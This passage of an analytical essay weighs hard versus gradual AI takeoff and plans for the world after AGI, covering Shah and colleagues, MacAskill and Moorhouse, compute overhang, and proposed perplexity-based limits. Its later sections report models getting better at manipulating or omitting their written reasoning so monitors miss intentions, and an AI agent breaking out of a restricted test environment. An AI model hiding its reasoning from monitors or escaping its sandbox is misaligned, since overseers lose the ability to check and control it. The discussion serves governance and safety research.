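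Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach, but he emphasised how much might still be possible. He had once suggested that a superhuman world might achieve any goal people could state and measure. He then asked what people would do after that. If he was right, knowing the limits of technology would be little help in predicting what people would choose to do within them.

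### Goldfish and fog

Vinge's remaining defence was that people would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands people. Hanson replied that the comparison treats intelligence as a single scale on which each creature is baffled by those far above it. He thought the important difference was that people have general language and abstract thought, which goldfish apparently lack. These abilities let a person understand a great many unfamiliar things if someone explains them in enough detail, and groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member.

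Another contributor, Hal Finney, argued that even insects predict people quite well for their own purposes. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is often enough to keep it alive. Similarly, people might predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that affect them most without following its thoughts. But the butterfly inherited its caution from ancestors that lived among large animals for millions of years, and that caution doesn't protect it from a new pesticide. In a hard takeoff, people would have no time to develop similar habits.

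Hanson therefore rejected the idea of an "opaque wall". He saw a view of the future that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with "no sharp horizon". New kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but its nearer and more general features would still be easier to make out than the rest.

Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply, but he described a world in which Hanson's and Bostrom's tools would work badly. Economics and ethics both assume separate individuals, each with its own interests. Vinge imagined billions of connected minds whose boundaries keep shifting. They might join to work on a hard problem and later split into smaller minds, some no larger than a human one. He compared them to bacteria, which exchange genes even between very different types, and to companies, whose knowledge can survive their failure. A mind that lost a competition might become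 part of the winner. To predict how such minds would trade, an economist would first have to decide how many there were, and that number might change every second.

This is Vinge's best case for unknowability, because it shows how a concept used in almost every forecast could stop applying. But he built the picture from bacteria, companies and computer networks, which people already understand. Hanson had made the same point about Vinge's fiction, which drew on current ideas about the mind to suggest what future minds might be like. The picture therefore fits a future that is very hard to predict better than one that is impossible to predict.

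### Speed and understanding

How quickly the world changes and how well people can understand the result are separate questions, and each answer to one is compatible with each answer to the other:

| | People can understand much of what follows | People can understand very little of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard takeoff** | Within a week, one AI takes control and pursues a goal that its makers published | Within a week, superhuman minds begin to merge and divide, and nobody can tell what any of them wants |
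| **Gradual takeoff** | Over thirty years, AI spreads through the economy much as electricity did, and people still run its organisations | Over thirty years, each generation of minds designs a slightly stranger one, until the last has no concerns that people at the start would recognise |

Vinge worried most about a sudden and incomprehensible change, while More's surge is closer to a gradual and comprehensible one. Bostrom's track hypothesis describes how a sudden change could have a foreseeable outcome. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats very rapid change as partly foreseeable, since it lists problems to expect, such as new weapons and disputes over resources in space.

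The possibility most easily overlooked in arguments for planning is a gradual takeoff that still leads to an incomprehensible future. Moravec, who expected a smooth transition, described a future in which biological humans keep the Earth while machines compete fiercely everywhere else. People who became machines might understand each step, but those who stayed behind might eventually understand very little of what happened beyond Earth, even though the change was never sudden.

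Speed affects understanding in practice. Damien Sullivan, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, thought that an open-minded person could understand anything a superintelligence did, given enough time and data. But he accepted that minds a thousand times faster than ours might still overwhelm us. Such a mind would do nearly three years of human thinking each day. If people could follow its reasoning only as fast as a human could have produced it, they would fall behind by almost that much every day.

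### When a sudden takeoff is easier to foresee

A hard takeoff that happens soon may in some ways be easier to reason about than a gradual one, because the world just before it would look much like today's. Someone who expects one next spring can find out which companies have the most computing power, who runs them, how they train their models and which laws apply. Planning for a gradual takeoff that ends in 2045 requires forecasting nearly twenty years of elections, inventions, bankruptcies and perhaps wars, while AI changes all of them. A hard takeoff that began in 2060 would not have this advantage, because nobody can now describe the world it would start from.

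A hard takeoff might also make the future easier to predict by leaving fewer participants to consider. If a single AI gained control, the outcome would depend mostly on its goals. If thousands of companies, governments and AI systems shaped the outcome together, a forecaster would need to know all their goals and how they would interact.

A forecast can be easy without being comforting, as Yudkowsky's ice cube example shows. People also couldn't correct a wrong forecast about the AI's goals once the takeoff had begun. Vinge's 2005 warning that a hard takeoff might be beyond rational planning is more convincing about the few hours or days of the takeoff than about the years before it, when people would still be dealing with companies, governments and computers they knew.

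## Plans for the world after AGI and how far they need a gradual takeoff

People would have to make most of their preparations for a hard takeoff before it began. One way to find out how far planning needs a gradual takeoff is therefore to ask which parts of existing plans would still work if the transition took weeks instead of years.

### A contest for hopeful futures

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a hopeful world in 2045. Each entry needed a year-by-year timeline, short stories about daily life and answers to questions about how the world worked. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and that AI was changing one part of the economy after another. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union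 and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe.

One critic complained that this world had no takeoff, not even a slow one. The critic argued that if AI were improving itself to any degree, it would already have disrupted world politics and revolutionised many industries at the same time.

A defender answered with Christiano's definition, under which world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. If AGI arrives halfway through the eight-year doubling, four years of that doubling remain. The first two-year doubling takes another two, so at least six years pass before growth becomes explosive. The contest's world, set five years after AGI, would not yet have reached that point.

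The defender's arithmetic works, but the five years would be turbulent. World output would double over four years of 9% annual growth (an eight-year doubling) and one year of 41% growth (a two-year doubling). The defender also dated AGI early, to when AI had roughly doubled the growth rate. AI that can do almost any intellectual task might come later on the same path, leaving less time. Nor does a growth rate explain why three rival powers would stay in balance while their economies changed so fast. The organisers required this balance, so the contest assumed that institutions would persist (premise 4) without giving a reason.

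The timelines would be useless after a sudden takeoff. The stories might still be somewhat useful as descriptions of what people want, because anyone who could choose a superintelligence's values would need to know what sort of future to aim for.

### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more explicit about their assumptions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they rely on "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. They don't assume anything about speed in calendar time. If AI systems start doing the research, both inputs and capabilities could grow very quickly.

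Shah and colleagues' method of finding mistakes depends on this assumption. Developers test each system, find where their safety techniques fail, and fix them before building something much stronger. Shah and colleagues accept that this would break down if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, because developers would very probably have missed some major problem.

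The method can also fail without a jump if small steps come faster than developers can test them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would double about every 110 days, leaving developers ample time for a month of safety tests per doubling. If progress became ten times faster, effective compute would double about every 11 days.

Only part of the plan would remain in place after a sudden takeoff. Besides training models to behave well, Shah and colleagues want developers to monitor them and restrict what they can access, in case the training fails. These safeguards would still be there, but developers would have tested them against much weaker systems. The plan is also more about reaching AGI safely than about living with it. It concentrates on misuse and on AI that pursues the wrong goals, and mostly leaves aside harms that arise when many people and systems interact and none is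 clearly at fault, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse plan for a much wider range of problems in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years unless developers agree to slow down.

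MacAskill and Moorhouse reach this conclusion by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to match it, grows at least 25-fold a year. Computing power for running models grows about two and a half times a year, and each year the same amount of computing power can do roughly ten times as much work of the same quality. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold if slow experiments hold researchers back. In their cautious scenario, AI first matches human researchers, and its research effort then grows ten-million-fold over the next decade, even though training runs stop getting larger and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement.

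The margin looks enormous, but it depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cotra estimates that researchers at Anthropic must work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. This suggests that the value of extra thinking can fall quickly, but a ten-million-fold increase in thinking might still be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after it starts the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Machines and weapons improve ten times as fast, but people still need as much time as before to think, argue and sleep. This takeoff would be slow in that it lasts years, but governments would have little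 chance to learn by trial and error.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to miss many of the major problems an intelligence explosion would bring, just as someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of that century's. They therefore favour preparations that would help in many futures and waste little if the explosion never comes.

For some problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument that people should concentrate on making superintelligence safe and let it solve everything else. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, a large manual search today would gain little. But a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and the superintelligence that arrived later would then belong to that group.

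Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have that reason to share. The agreement would therefore have to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such a commitment credible.

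Their proposals would fare very differently in a takeoff that lasted only a few weeks:

| Proposal | What would be left in a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|
| Agree on rules for claiming resources in space | The rules, if whoever controls the superintelligence obeys them |
| Spread data centres across several democratic countries | The data centres, though one project might still outgrow the rest |
| Decide how AI should act when its instructions conflict | Nearly everything, if training gives the AI the intended character |
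| Help responsible people into positions of power | Whoever already holds office |
| Give officials AI advisers they trust | Only the advisers already in use |
| Declare an emergency when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers | Very little, because superintelligence might arrive before officials could meet |

A sudden takeoff would also remove some of the problems. If AI went from weak to superintelligent in a week, nobody would have time to use moderately capable AI to organise a coup. Almost everything would depend on whether the superintelligence had good goals and who controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper largely to oppose the belief that only alignment matters. Much of their case therefore needs an interval between the arrival of AI that can cause these problems and the arrival of AI that can solve them, but that interval can be turbulent and hard to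 forecast in detail.

### Why people began to plan

Some of the first people to plan for the world after AGI expected a sudden takeoff, which suggests that such planning doesn't depend on expecting a gradual one. In 2004 Yudkowsky, who expected a hard takeoff, proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, yet he spent much of *Superintelligence* on which values to give an AI and how to share the benefits.

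Belief in gradual progress influenced some later plans. On its 2025 page, OpenAI attributes its step-by-step releases to a change of view about continuity, and Shah and colleagues say that their testing relies on gradual progress. This belief explains why the developers expect to learn from one system how to make the next one safe, but not why they thought the subject had become urgent.

Authors more often point to short timelines as a reason to plan now. In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for public control over the most powerful systems and admitted that they didn't yet know how to design it. Their reason for raising the matter, stated in the opening reproduced in *[Linkpost] Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, was that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most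 fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. Shah and colleagues considered powerful AI plausible by 2030 and wanted safeguards that developers could put in place at short notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise start from a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade.

They support that forecast with recent progress in AI. The best language models of 2019 could barely write coherently. In early 2023 the best models were hardly better than chance on a test of PhD-level science questions, and two years later the best models outscored experts. Pachocki recalls that after the first promising results from reasoning models in 2023, he and a colleague spent the night at the office. They were trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert other people.

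The effects of working systems and short timelines are hard to separate, because seeing the systems improve made people expect AGI sooner. The contest came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have inspired it. But the contest assumed AGI would arrive by 2040, only 18 years away, while the median forecast on Metaculus had recently been about fifty years away.

The effect of new money is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, which may have made it easier to approve new projects. But the contest's prizes cost a tiny fraction of that, so a much poorer organisation could have paid for them. These authors don't mention money, but that is weak evidence that it had no effect, because people seldom say that a grant made them care about a subject.

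People's stated reasons may also be incomplete. Still, they support the view that short timelines and working systems led people to make plans much better than the view that a new belief in gradualness did. That belief seems to have affected what kind of plans people made more than whether they made any.

### Starting early to make the takeoff slower

Some people treat a gradual takeoff as a goal. One argument, which *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs from Altman's statements, is that developers should build AGI early, while the world has little spare computing power.

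Spare computing power, or "compute overhang", matters because developers can use it all at once. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows two and a half times a year. If governments banned large training runs for four years while factories kept making chips, developers would have 39 times as much computing power when the ban ended as when it began. They could then scale up in one step instead of gradually over four years. If they had used the chips as they arrived, they would have had no surplus to make that jump.

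The argument also relies on cooperation being easier early on. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were building the most advanced models, and most took the risks seriously. Later there might be more companies, stronger commercial pressure and rivals in China. A few cautious companies would find it easier to agree to go slowly during the takeoff.

One reader of the post estimated that, if better algorithms contribute as much to progress as better hardware, a pause might gain six months at the present level of AI but lose three months at a more advanced level. The pause would then do more harm than good if a month during takeoff was worth more than two months beforehand. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, because researchers could study the systems that worried them. By that estimate, the pause would gain six months and lose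 the equivalent of 30. The three-month loss and the tenfold value are both guesses, and the result would reverse if either were low enough.

The weakest point is the assumption that the supply of chips won't change with demand. Companies buy chips largely because they expect AI to be profitable, so a long ban would probably reduce their orders, and less computing power would accumulate. An early success would lead investors to pay for more factories and data centres. Developers could then use up all the spare computing power in one year and have far more the next.

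Another reader objected that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because its speed may depend mostly on how hard AI is to improve. In that case, starting early would leave less time to prepare without making the transition longer. Someone who replied, apparently one of the post's two authors, agreed that companies probably have more control over when AGI arrives than over how fast it then improves.

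MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a version of the argument based on software. If developers find more algorithmic improvements now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, and the feedback loop will reach the limits of the available hardware sooner. But the same improvements would also let AI take over the research sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the best possible algorithms are far better than today's, so using up a few years' worth of ideas might hardly reduce what is left.

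Companies did start early, and progress at Anthropic has sped up. That doesn't refute the argument, because nobody can observe how abruptly AI would have improved if companies had waited.

### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

Someone who doubts that an early start will slow the takeoff can try to slow it directly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki thinks present progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and considers this the natural result if nobody changes course. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards this because it sees no other way to stay at the forefront. But he doesn't think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. He wants companies to use increasingly automated research to improve safety, and to slow down together whenever their confidence in safety falls behind.

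Pachocki's main reason for concern is that OpenAI is losing its best way to check what its models intend. If developers reward a reasoning model only for its results, not for its written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide bad intentions in that reasoning, and a monitor can read them there. He reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger models can work out more without writing anything down.

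He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He suggests that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce the shared safety standards he wants.

That same weekend, OpenAI also published an account of how much AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki's position isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a company may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do so alone. He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others. But every company can give that reason for going faster, so it is a poor basis for a slowdown.

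Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's AI-brake theory frighten us", makes a similar criticism. It argues that if Pachocki says both that OpenAI must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will happen. It also argues that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that international safety standards would write the present ranking of companies into law. Finally, it asks how OpenAI could trust an automated researcher to solve alignment if it can't reliably monitor that researcher. Pachocki partly answers this by wanting people to stay involved and progress to wait for better monitoring, but a slowdown that preserves everyone's position would still be much more attractive to the leader than to a follower.

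There may still be room for agreement. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia which found that rival AI companies could slow down if they had enough trust and transparency. Each company might willingly wait six months if it could check that its rivals were waiting too and not using the time to get ahead.

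### Agreed limits and how to measure them

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that companies could check. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that it lost ground to its rivals as a result.

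They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it gives probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 to the two that actually come next, the geometric mean is 1/8 and its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing each time among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

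Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before, and they show that this measure can miss large improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through reasoning and other training done after a model has learned to predict text. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score might not have stopped any of that improvement. Scores then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Yudkowsky commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so it would be hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

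On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its models' predictions, put its computing power into reinforcement learning, and keep building more capable AI without breaking the agreement.

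A limit on perplexity might still help people monitor a model by reading its reasoning, even if it did little to restrain what the model could do. Pachocki worries that stronger pretrained models can think more without writing anything down. That ability comes from pretraining, the stage of training that perplexity measures.

Regulators also couldn't choose one loss value for every company. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Companies could fix this by testing all their models on the same secret collection of text, if they agreed on who would keep it.

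Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would reveal recursive self-improvement more directly than a model's ability to predict text. But someone has to decide what counts as work done by AI, and a company near a limit would have an incentive to attribute more of it to humans.

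Outside inspectors could help, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. But the detailed evidence that rivals need to trust one another might also help them go faster. Anthropic, for example, described its cuts to the published version of METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An inspector who sees everything and publishes only a verdict could reduce this problem, if all the rivals trust the inspector.

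Even a well-enforced limit might produce a takeoff that is slow but not continuous. If every company stopped at a threshold for two years while their computing power grew two and a half times a year, they would have more than six times as much computing power when the threshold was raised. They would also have two years of unused ideas, so their next models could be much more capable than their last. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a different limit, on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. That would restrict the size of each step as well as the time between steps, but it needs a measure of capability that companies can agree on and can't easily game.
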